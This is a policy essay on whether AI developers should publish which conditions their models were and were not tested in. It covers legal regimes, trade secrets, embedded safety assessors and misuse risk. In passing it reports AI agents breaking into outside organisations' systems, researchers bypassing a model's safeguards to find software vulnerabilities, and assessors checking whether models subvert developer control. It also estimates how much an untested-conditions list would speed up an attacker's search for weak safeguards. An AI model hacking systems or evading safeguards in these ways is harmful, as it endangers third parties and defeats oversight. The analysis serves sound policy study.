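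The EU AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after incidents in which their AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems. The Office considered the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said the requests also covered how companies monitor the use of their models. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the incidents.

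Intended uses don't feature in these accounts, and they probably weren't an early priority when agents were hacking other companies. Deployers may have to raise the issue themselves. On 31 July the Commission opened a *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), where they can report developers they believe have broken Articles 53 to 55. If the clinic's developer refused to answer its question about Tagalog, the clinic could complain that it lacked the understanding of the model's limitations that Article 53 requires.

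### What each reader can see

Suppose a large developer trains a closed model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, sells it in California, New York and the EU, and follows the EU's Code of Practice. It also supplies the model to a US federal agency.

| Regime | A member of the public | A deployer | A regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Supported languages, intended uses, general restrictions and summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | The same as the public | The same, plus reports of critical safety incidents and confidential summaries of risks from the developer's own use of its models |
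| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same as in California | The same as the public | The same as in California, plus details of the company's owners and contacts |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice (enforceable since August 2026) | A summary of training content, contact details and sometimes a summary of the Model Report | Intended or restricted uses, suitable or unsuitable types of system and the usage policy, with more detail on request | The Model Report, with expected use and systemic risk results; on request, the deployer's documents and a description of the testing data |
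| US federal purchasing (December 2025 memorandum) | Nothing further | The purchasing agency receives the usage policy and a card | No separate regulator |

A patient in Los Angeles could therefore have a right to see intended uses that a patient in Rome could not demand to see. But the AI Office knows much more about the model than California's officials do, and a clinic in Rome can ask the developer questions that SB 53 gives a clinic in Los Angeles no right to have answered.

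As worded, the required entries do not include a list of untested conditions. Annex XI includes the developer's "methodology on the identification of limitations", but a developer can describe how it looks for weaknesses without saying which conditions it hasn't tested. The Code's glossary suggests developers could show their tests are valid by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. This is closer to a list of untested conditions, but it is one option among several, it concerns tests for systemic risk, and it is intended for the AI Office.

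A developer could therefore comply with all four regimes and say publicly that its model supports Tagalog and is meant for "customer support", without telling the clinic whether anyone has tested it on a patient's symptoms.

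## What would the public gain from disclosure?

Deployers and researchers would gain the most from a published envelope, because they can act on a list of untested conditions. Patients and other users would gain mostly through them, since few people read such documents. Nearly all the benefits depend on the list being accurate, and outsiders currently have no good way to check that.

### Who would use a published envelope

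A deployer would learn where to start testing. If the developer had published that it never tested messages mixing Tagalog and English, the clinic could have tried those first. Publication would also keep deployers from repeating each other's work. Suppose 200 clinics build similar assistants, and each must grade 300 replies to discover that the model handles mixed messages badly, which the developer may have known from the beginning. At a minute per reply, that is 5 hours for each clinic and 1,000 hours altogether.

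Users could adjust how far they trust a reply. A mother who learns that nobody has tested the assistant on children's symptoms might phone an emergency line instead. An adult patient might take advice to go to hospital more seriously after learning that the assistant had done well in tests on adults. But the clinic controls what appears on the screen, so disclosure helps these users only if the clinic passes the information on.

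Disclosure would let researchers focus on uses that developers haven't tested. A university in Manila can already test a model on triage in Tagalog, but it can't tell whether the developer has privately run the same test, so it can't judge whether the work is worth the money.

Publication would also create a dated record before any accident. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that disclosures give outsiders something verifiable to check later claims against. The paper is about models that developers use inside their own companies, but the same reasoning applies here. If a developer states in March that it has not tested medical triage and a patient comes to harm in June, neither the developer nor the clinic can easily misrepresent what it knew. This requires someone to keep the March version, because developers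 revise their model cards.

Charnock and colleagues also expect disclosure to improve developers' conduct, partly because companies like to look more responsible than their rivals. That seems plausible, though one finding they cite, that employees tend to work better when they expect an audit, is only loosely related to AI testing.

Finally, buyers could compare models. If they did, they might reward the developers that test most, and those developers would then publish without a law requiring it.

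### Would good developers disclose anyway?

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that sellers of good products will disclose their quality, and that buyers will then think worse of any seller who stays silent. Grossman made the argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*.

In a hypothetical market, three developers sell similar models. Buyers care about 100 conditions, of which the developers have tested 90, 60 and 30. Buyers know these three figures but not which developer each belongs to. They will pay $1 a month for every condition they expect a developer to have tested. Each developer can publish its figure for free or say nothing, but it can't lie.

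| Who has disclosed so far | What buyers pay a silent developer | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | (90 + 60 + 30) ÷ 3 = $60 | The developer with 90 discloses and gets $90 |
| The developer with 90 | (60 + 30) ÷ 2 = $45 | The developer with 60 discloses and gets $60 |
| The developers with 90 and 60 | $30 | The last developer gets $30 whether it discloses or not |

The same thing happens with any number of developers, because the best of the silent ones always has a better figure than the silent group's average, so it gains by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. Buyers end up knowing every developer's figure, including that of the one that never published.

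The best-known AI developers have low transparency scores, which suggests that this isn't happening. The argument relies on several assumptions, most of which probably don't hold in the market for AI models.

### Why silence often pays

Buyers must be able to trust the figures. If the developer with 30 can claim 90 without consequences, all three will claim 90. Buyers will then ignore the claims and pay each developer $60, and the developer that did the most testing will lose its $30 reward. Penalties for lying would help, but SB 53's bans on false statements don't cover claims about languages.

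Buyers also have to notice silence and draw the right conclusion. Suppose half of them assume that a silent developer is average and pay it $60, while the other half work out that it must be the one with 30 and pay it $30. The worst developer then gets an average of $45 per buyer by staying silent, $15 more than it would get by disclosing. If only one buyer in ten looks at disclosures, publishing raises even the best developer's average price by just a tenth of $30, or $3, so it would stay silent if publishing cost more than that per buyer.

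People seem to be too trusting when information is withheld. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran a laboratory game in which one player saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or withhold it, and the other player then guessed it. Players revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, but the guessers still guessed too high when a number was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. A deployer choosing a model gets very little such feedback.

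In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000), Alan Mathios compared supermarket sales of salad dressing before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory. Low-fat dressings already had labels before the law, but most of the fattier ones did not. After the law took effect, the fattiest dressings lost market share. Voluntary disclosure had therefore left shoppers without information that changed what they bought once they had it.

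A simple benchmark score can also draw buyers' attention away from a more useful disclosure. A buyer can see in seconds which developer has the best score on a famous exam, even if that developer tested only 30 conditions, whereas comparing two lists of 100 conditions might take an afternoon. If most buyers go by the exam, developers have a reason to spend their money on improving the score rather than testing more conditions.

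A total such as "90 out of 100 conditions tested" could itself become a misleading score. A developer that chose its own 100 conditions could pick easy ones, and the total doesn't show whether the model passed. The list of tested conditions would be more useful to the clinic, which needs to know about triage in Tagalog. The developer that tested 30 conditions might have included it even if the one that tested 90 did not.

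### Do people read model cards and warnings?

The evidence on AI documentation is limited, and it measures interest more than safety. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Weixin Liang, Nazneen Rajani, Xinyu Yang and colleagues, 2024) covers cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers usually filled in the section on training, but the sections on limitations and evaluation were among those they most often left empty. The researchers then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found that adding them was moderately associated with more weekly downloads. Developers may therefore have some incentive to write cards, but the downloads don't show whether anyone read the limitations or changed their plans because of them.

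Ordinary users hardly read long documents. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. About 74% skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms that gave away their first-born child as payment. Patients writing to a clinic at night are unlikely to read more carefully.

Short warnings inside a chatbot's answer change behaviour. For *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao, Mihaela Vorvoreanu and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers opened with first-person uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect.

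Less trust isn't always better, though. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson had 400 people answer logic questions or estimate quantities in images, then see a model's advice and answer again. Some saw a disclaimer, some saw the uncertain parts of the advice highlighted, and some had to work out the model's answer from its reasoning. These changes reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, but generally did not make them better at telling when to rely on the model.

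A blanket warning applies to good and bad answers alike. A published envelope would let a clinic be more selective. It could, for example, show "Nobody has tested this assistant on children's symptoms" only when a message concerns a child. It is unclear whether patients would act on that warning, but the clinic can't write it without knowing what the developer has tested.

### The US label for health software

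The United States recently required something close to a deployment envelope for predictive AI in certified health records, but has now dropped the requirement. It came from HTI-1, a rule the federal health department finalised in late 2023. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes it as the first federal transparency requirement for such software.

From January 2025, makers of certified health record software had to disclose to its users, though not to patients, 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied with it, such as a sepsis alert. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists several of them, including who paid for the tool, which patients it was for, its known risks and how well it performed. Another was "cautioned out-of-scope use", the tasks, situations or patients for which the developer advised against using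 the tool. According to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, the software had to give users a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. A nurse looking at a sepsis alert could therefore find out whether its maker had warned against using it for children.

In December 2025 the department proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove these "model cards". Reed Smith, a law firm, reports that it did so because nobody had demonstrated that the cards were clinically useful and because removing them fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a summary from the office that runs the certification programme, argues more generally that the criteria it wanted to cut described established features, duplicated other rules or impeded innovation.

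The challenge about usefulness is fair, because if doctors never opened the descriptions, developers were doing paperwork that nobody used. But the requirement had been in force for less than a year, which is very little time to demonstrate a clinical benefit. Some benefits would also be hard to see. A hospital committee that reads the out-of-scope entry and decides not to use a tool for children may have prevented an accident, but no patient record will show it. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels. The salad dressing example suggests that such labels can matter even if most shoppers ignore them.

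The department finalised HTI-5 on 26 October 2026, after retreating a long way on other subjects. Covington (2026), another law firm, counted 34 of 60 certification criteria that the proposal would have eliminated, and the final rule removes only 14. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) calls the final version significantly scaled back. The rule still removed the model card requirement, along with a duty to manage the risks of the tools. The savings reported in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) are for the whole rule, not for the model cards alone.

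ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), brings all the changes into force by 1 January 2027, two years after the cards became compulsory. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. A large hospital group might get it, but a small clinic has much less bargaining power. Anyone who wants a similar rule for general-purpose models should probably record from the first day how often people open the documents and what they decide afterwards, so that there is evidence if a later government asks whether the documents are useful.

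### Could an envelope give false assurance?

A published envelope could also leave some people worse off. If the clinic reads "Tagalog: tested", it may skip its own test, even though the developer tested the model only on exam questions. A developer could publish only the conditions in which its model did well. More detail about each test would make the clinic's mistake less likely, but it wouldn't reveal that a list was false or selective.

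Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, criticizes California's SB 53 for having no systematic way to verify what companies publish. The group argues that enforcement therefore depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. It quotes a report commissioned by the state's governor, which warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and gave the tobacco industry as an example of companies distorting what the public understood.

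The usual reply is that outside assessors can check the claims. This has worked at least once for a related kind of document. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined part of a public risk report that Anthropic issued in August 2026, with access to the private version and a good deal of other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An ordinary reader of the public report would have struggled to establish that. Anthropic's published claim gave METR something to dispute, but METR also needed the private data to dispute it.

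### What embedded assessors may publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to let assessors work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its alternative is to show the information to assessors and have them publish their evidence and conclusions.

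Six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

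These terms are better on paper than the previous ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that earlier review. Anthropic made no redactions, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report. For its next assessment, about how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR saw much more but could publish much less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to give its main conclusions and to describe what kind of evidence was missing.

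A committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter dated 4 December, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The public therefore still has to rely on trust, although trusting METR is a real improvement on trusting Anthropic, since METR has less reason to flatter the company.

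OpenAI's terms have also loosened. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published about GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their developer's control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report any refusal to confirm.

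Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a shorter, six-week pilot starting in December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the lab takes no payment and will report which of its access requests OpenAI turned down. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

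Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised assessors "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but concluded that the company had fallen short of the promise. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

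These assessments concern misaligned models, monitoring and the pace of AI research, not whether a model suits a clinic. Those subjects are more dangerous and arguably the right place to start, but checking an envelope should be much easier. An assessor could pick entries at random from the published list, ask for the test records and rerun a few tests. If 9 of a developer's 90 claimed conditions were false, a random check of 20 would catch at least one of them about 91% of the time. A developer that expected such a check would have good reason not to pad its list, and one that had tested all 90 conditions could expect buyers to believe it.

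## Would disclosure give away trade secrets?

A developer could publish most of a deployment envelope without giving away trade secrets. Supported languages and intended uses are selling points, and customers can measure much of a model's performance themselves. The developer has a better case for keeping its test questions, customers' failure rates and expansion plans secret. But it could withhold all of these and still tell the clinic with the night assistant that it never tested triage in Tagalog.

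### The legal test

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. California's statute is similar. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive protects information if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. In both the US and the EU, a combination of well-known facts can qualify, so a long list of tested conditions might be a trade secret even if each entry is unremarkable.

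US trade secret law allows reverse engineering, and the EU directive allows people to observe, study and test a product that its maker has put on the market. A developer that sells access to a model will therefore struggle to claim that the model's typical mistakes are secret, because rivals can lawfully look for them by testing it.

Even if information qualifies as a trade secret, a government may still be able to require its publication. The EU directive leaves in place any law that makes companies disclose trade secrets in the public interest. In the United States, however, a trade secret can be property, and the Constitution may require the government to pay for property it takes.

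### Seven kinds of information

| Information | Can outsiders find it out? | Could it be a trade secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Supported languages | Yes, from the marketing or by trying the model | No |
| Intended uses | Yes, because the developer sells the model on them | No, except for uses it hasn't announced |
| List of tested conditions | No, they can only guess | Possibly, if it is very detailed |
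| Test results | Often, by running similar tests | Sometimes |
| Test sets | No, unless the developer used public ones | Yes |
| Failure rates by customer type | Each customer knows only its own | Yes |
| Planned markets | No, until the launch | Yes, until the launch |

The list of tested conditions is the hardest to classify. Outsiders can't reconstruct it, but the developer would still have to show that its secrecy makes it valuable. The developer could plausibly show this for a spreadsheet of 8,640 combinations with the number of trials in each, because rivals could see how it divides its testing budget. The claim is much less plausible for one line stating that triage in Tagalog is untested, because a rival can't build anything with that information.

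Test results can be trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects a pesticide maker's health and safety data as property if state law treats the data as a trade secret. But rivals could have used Monsanto's data to get their own pesticides approved. An AI company needs no such approval and can't do much with the error rate of another company's model.

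The case for secrecy is stronger for test sets, because they are expensive to build and easy to copy. Suppose a developer pays clinicians $100 an hour to write 300 symptom messages in Tagalog, each with the correct level of urgency. At half an hour per message, the set costs $15,000. A rival that wants a comparable test has to spend about as much, unless the developer publishes the messages along with its score and the rival can copy them for free. Once the messages are public, later models may also learn the answers from their training data, which would spoil the test for everyone.

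Failure rates by customer type can reveal information about individual customers as well as the developer. If a developer has two hospital customers that use the model equally often and publishes an average failure rate of 4% for hospitals, a hospital that knows its own rate is 2% can work out that the other's is 6%. The developer could avoid this by publishing rates only for groups with many customers.

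The clearest trade secret is which markets a developer plans to enter. An envelope describes the current model, so it doesn't have to include those plans. But a developer usually tests its model for a new market before entering it, so a complete list of tests would reveal some plans early.

### What developers could lose

A list of tests suggests where a developer expects to make money. If the developer has tested hospital triage in Tagalog, Vietnamese and Indonesian, a rival can guess that it is trying to sell to hospitals in Southeast Asia and approach them first. A very specific entry, such as a test on one insurer's claim forms, might identify a customer.

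The list could also save rivals research. The AI company xAI argues that competitors who learned which sources it trains on would immediately acquire the ones they lacked (xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026)). Similarly, a developer may spend months discovering through testing that its model fails when patients mix two languages, and a rival that reads about the failure can check its own model the same day. This helps patients, but the developer that did the work gets no reward for it.

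Rivals could also advertise the gaps that a company discloses. A salesperson could show a hospital that another company's model has 40 untested conditions without mentioning that her own company's has 70. The first company to publish would lose business for being honest. That is a commercial harm, but it is different from theft of know-how. In a 1983 case about public access to drug regulators' records, a US appeals court limited "competitive harm" to harm from rivals' use of proprietary information and excluded embarrassing publicity. If a law made every developer answer the same questions, the hospital could look up both lists, which would remove most of the disadvantage.

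Companies may also investigate less if they have to publish what they find. Charnock and colleagues raise this concern about companies' internal governance, and it applies to testing too. If a developer had to disclose only failures, it could avoid disclosing any by not looking for them. Requiring it to list untested conditions as well would reduce this incentive, because readers could see what it hadn't tested.

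### Secrecy claims over self-driving cars

Courts have considered whether companies may hide the operating limits of automated cars. In October 2021 the California DMV told Waymo that an anonymous third party had asked to see Waymo's application for a deployment permit, according to The Next Web (2022). Waymo sued the agency to keep large parts of the application secret. GovTech reported that these parts included the constraints on how Waymo's cars handled San Francisco's tunnels, tight curves and steep hills.

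A state judge granted Waymo a preliminary injunction in February 2022. According to Gizmodo's *Court Lets Waymo Keep Its Secrets*, she reasoned that nobody had told her of any urgent need for the information, and that releasing it could show competitors how the cars were designed and operated. Waymo now publishes the outer boundary of its operating domain, so a company can evidently disclose that much and keep the engineering detail private. The judge might have weighed the interests differently if someone had shown an urgent need. A clinic about to let a model advise patients could show one.

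A more recent ruling favours disclosure of operating limits. The Washington Post sued NHTSA under the Freedom of Information Act for data on crashes involving Tesla's driving systems. Tesla argued that competitors could use the data to judge how effective each version of its technology was, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. In April 2026 a federal judge accepted that the version data and crash narratives were confidential, but could not conclude that NHTSA had shown any harm from releasing the data on the operational design domain, as Mealey's reported in *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The claim to withhold that data failed even though the Act's exemption covers confidential business information as well as trade secrets. A company with better evidence of harm might still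 win.

### xAI's suit against California

The main US case on AI disclosure concerns training data. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The summary must cover 12 topics, such as the sources, the number of data points and whether the data includes personal information. xAI sued the state's attorney general on 29 December 2025 and posted a short summary the next day.

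xAI's trade-secret argument relies on *Monsanto*. The company says it protects the sources, sizes and cleaning methods of its datasets with confidentiality agreements and restricted access. It argues that if California forces it to publish this information, the state destroys the company's right to exclude others from it and must pay compensation, which AB 2013 doesn't provide. xAI also objects that the law applies retroactively to models released since January 2022, even though the company began building its own in 2023, before legislators had introduced the bill.

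xAI's second argument is that the law compels speech. The First Amendment protects a speaker's choice to leave things out, including facts, so xAI wants the courts to apply "strict scrutiny". California would then have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. The company also calls the law too vague, since a summary could be "100 words or 100 pages".

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets. But xAI had acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping data, and it hadn't alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about xAI's "generalizations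 and hypotheticals".

The speech argument came closer to succeeding. The judge thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products. He therefore applied a less demanding test, under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. He still thought xAI had a "distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026), but an injunction requires a likelihood of success.

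xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

Supporters of the law want a still more lenient test for factual product information. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, compares the summaries to an ingredient label. Mondaq's *When courts become the regulator* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic posted theirs without suing, which makes xAI's fears harder to believe. This argument is only partly convincing, because OpenAI's summary names just broad groups of sources and so may mainly show that a company can comply without revealing much.

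### From training data to statements about use

xAI's own motion contains a good argument for publishing test results. It says consumers care far more about how a model performs than about its training data, and that reports from developers or outside certifiers who test models are much more useful to them. It cites its own model cards as an example. Having argued this, xAI would find it awkward to claim that consumers have no use for a list of tested conditions.

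The trade-secret argument applies best to test sets. AB 2013 defines training to include testing and validation, so the law may already require a summary of some test data. The argument applies poorly to supported languages and intended uses, because a developer can hardly keep them secret while advertising them. After the March ruling, a developer that objected to publishing its tested conditions would probably also have to identify which entries were secret and explain how rivals would profit from them.

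Lawmakers could avoid two of xAI's other objections. A law that applied only to future models would give developers notice. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court found no taking of data that the company submitted after the law made clear the agency might disclose it. A law could also name the languages and high-risk tasks developers must address, which would leave much less doubt about how long the answer should be.

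The compelled-speech argument depends on what the law makes a developer say. "We have not tested medical triage in Tagalog" is a fact about a product, while a developer's view of which political uses are harmful is closer to an opinion. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required social media companies to report on their content-moderation policies.

A climate case is a looser parallel. In November 2026 the same court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). A list of tests resembles the reports the court allowed because it comes from the company's own records, while a forecast of how customers might misuse a model is more like the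 reports it blocked.

### Different details for different readers

Charnock and colleagues propose a compromise for models that developers use internally. The public would get a high-level summary, redacted where it would reveal too much. Regulators, and auditors bound by confidentiality agreements, would get the sensitive details through secure channels. Some facts, such as which family a model belongs to, would go to auditors and regulators first and become public after a short delay.

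This works less well for models on general sale. An internal model has no outside customers, but the clinic has to know a model's limits before building on it. A high-level summary such as "tested in healthcare" wouldn't help the clinic, so the public version would need entries for particular tasks and languages.

Delay also does more harm. Claude Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 after about three months. If Anthropic had waited six months to publish Fable 5's limits, customers would have received them about three months after its successor. A delay makes more sense for tests that reveal a planned market, and it could end on the day the developer starts selling there.

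Someone also has to decide which facts are sensitive. Charnock and colleagues leave this decision to developers until the risks of disclosure are clearer. For a model on sale, that would let a company call an embarrassing gap a trade secret. A fixed list of public entries would prevent this. Developers could still argue for exceptions, much as SB 53 lets them redact trade secrets if they describe what they removed.

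Developers can also give some readers more precise figures than others. Under the EU's *Model Documentation Form*, the AI Office receives a model's number of parameters, while national authorities and downstream providers receive only a range. A developer could similarly publish a failure rate as "between 1% and 5%" and give auditors the exact figure.

### What Article 78 keeps from patients

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect the trade secrets and confidential business information they obtain. They may request only the data they strictly need, and they must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. The duty of confidentiality has exceptions, including one for people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest, and it doesn't stop authorities from issuing warnings.

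Article 78 restricts officials but leaves developers free to publish their own documents. If a developer doesn't publish them, an official who learned from them that it had never tested triage in Tagalog would probably have to keep that confidential unless the gap justified a warning. The form applies Article 78 to information that developers give to authorities, but doesn't mention it for information they give to downstream providers. A developer that wants the clinic to keep a gap confidential would need a contract.

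Such a contract would leave patients worst off. Suppose the developer tells the clinic in confidence that it hasn't tested the assistant for triage in Tagalog, and the clinic uses it for that anyway. A patient with chest pain reads that she can wait until morning. Neither she nor her family doctor can tell that the advice comes from an untested use, and the clinic might have to break its contract to warn her. Developers could keep their test sets and customer data confidential and still let deployers tell users which conditions are untested.

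## Would disclosure help people misuse the model?

A published envelope would help attackers a lot only if it explained how the developer's safeguards detect misuse, and the clinic doesn't need to know that. Attackers would learn almost nothing new from a list of forbidden uses. A list of untested conditions could save them some searching, but many of its entries, such as medical triage in Tagalog, are no use to someone planning harm.

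### What an attacker could learn

Someone who wants a model's help with malware has to find conditions in which its safeguards are weak. If the developer publishes the conditions in which it hasn't tested them, or in which it knows they often fail, an attacker learns where to try first.

| What the developer publishes | Help to an attacker | Help to an honest reader |
|---|---|---|
| That a use is forbidden | Almost none | Shows which projects to drop |
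| That a condition is untested | A little, if the condition affects the safeguards | Shows what to test before relying on the model |
| How a safeguard detects misuse | A lot | Little, except to people who test safeguards |

Usage policies have been public for years, and nobody needs one to guess that an AI company forbids work on biological weapons.

A list of untested conditions may help an attacker less than it seems. Suppose an attacker can choose among 100 conditions, and the safeguards are weak in 5 of them. Trying conditions at random, the attacker needs on average (100 + 1) ÷ (5 + 1), or about 17, attempts to find a weak one. If the developer lists 40 conditions as untested and all 5 weak ones are among them, the average falls to 41 ÷ 6, or about 7, a saving of 10 attempts. That saving matters if each attempt could get the attacker's account suspended, but hardly matters if the attacker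 can automate the attempts without being noticed.

A list of known failures would help more, because it could show an attacker the conditions in which the model is weak. But many failures hurt only the person who relies on the answer. An attacker gains nothing from learning that the clinic's assistant reassures patients too readily in long conversations. A developer could publish failures like that in full and be more careful about disclosing the conditions in which the model stops refusing dangerous requests.

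Attackers would gain most from details of how safeguards work. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) points out that knowledge meant for defence can sometimes improve an attack. It cites Grover, a model researchers built to write fake news so they could learn to detect it. The team found that access to the detector could help someone produce articles it was less likely to catch, which is a reason to keep a detector private.

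### Security through obscurity

Computer security experts usually use "security through obscurity" to criticise a defence that works only while attackers don't know about it. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key. By the same reasoning, a developer that feels it must hide the conditions in which its model is weak should be fixing those weaknesses.

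The principle fits AI safeguards imperfectly. The owner of a cipher can publish its design because only the key has to stay secret, and the key is easy to change. Many AI safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and block those that look harmful. A classifier has no key, and anyone who knows exactly what it flags also knows what it lets through, so there is a reasonable case for keeping those details private.

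Shevlane and Dafoe set out conditions under which publishing information helps attackers or defenders. Publication does little for attackers who would have found the information anyway or who couldn't use it. It does most for those skilled enough to apply the information but not to discover it. Defenders gain if the information is new to them, a good fix exists and they can distribute it easily.

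Disclosing a software flaw usually helps defenders, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. When a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems in 2003, building owners had no simple remedy short of giving up master keys.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. AI misuse often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch like software. For example, criminals once faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices.

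Their conclusion applies only partly to a deployment envelope. They wrote about research that could give people new capabilities, whereas an envelope describes one product's weaknesses, so publishing it is closer to disclosing a software flaw. They also considered only the security benefits of publication, so the clinic's benefit would have to be added.

### Fixes for hosted and open models

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every user at once. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. When the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in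 over 99% of cases. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, less than three weeks after the suspension.

Anthropic also found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, publishing this weakness would have helped attackers little, since they could already get the same help elsewhere.

But the repair was less complete than a good software patch. The new classifier targets only one technique, and it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such bypasses. Each disclosed weakness could therefore lead to a fix that makes the model slightly worse for honest users.

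With open weights, the developer can release a corrected version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Someone who runs the model to do harm can strip out the trained refusals, so a list of gaps in those refusals is of little use to them. The greater danger is to products that other people have built on the model. If a clinic built its assistant on an open model, an attacker who read about a weakness could exploit it until the clinic replaced the model or added a filter. But only the clinic can protect its patients, so it needs the warning at least as much as the attacker wants it. The developer's best opportunity to fix such a weakness is before it releases the weights.

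### One model with two envelopes

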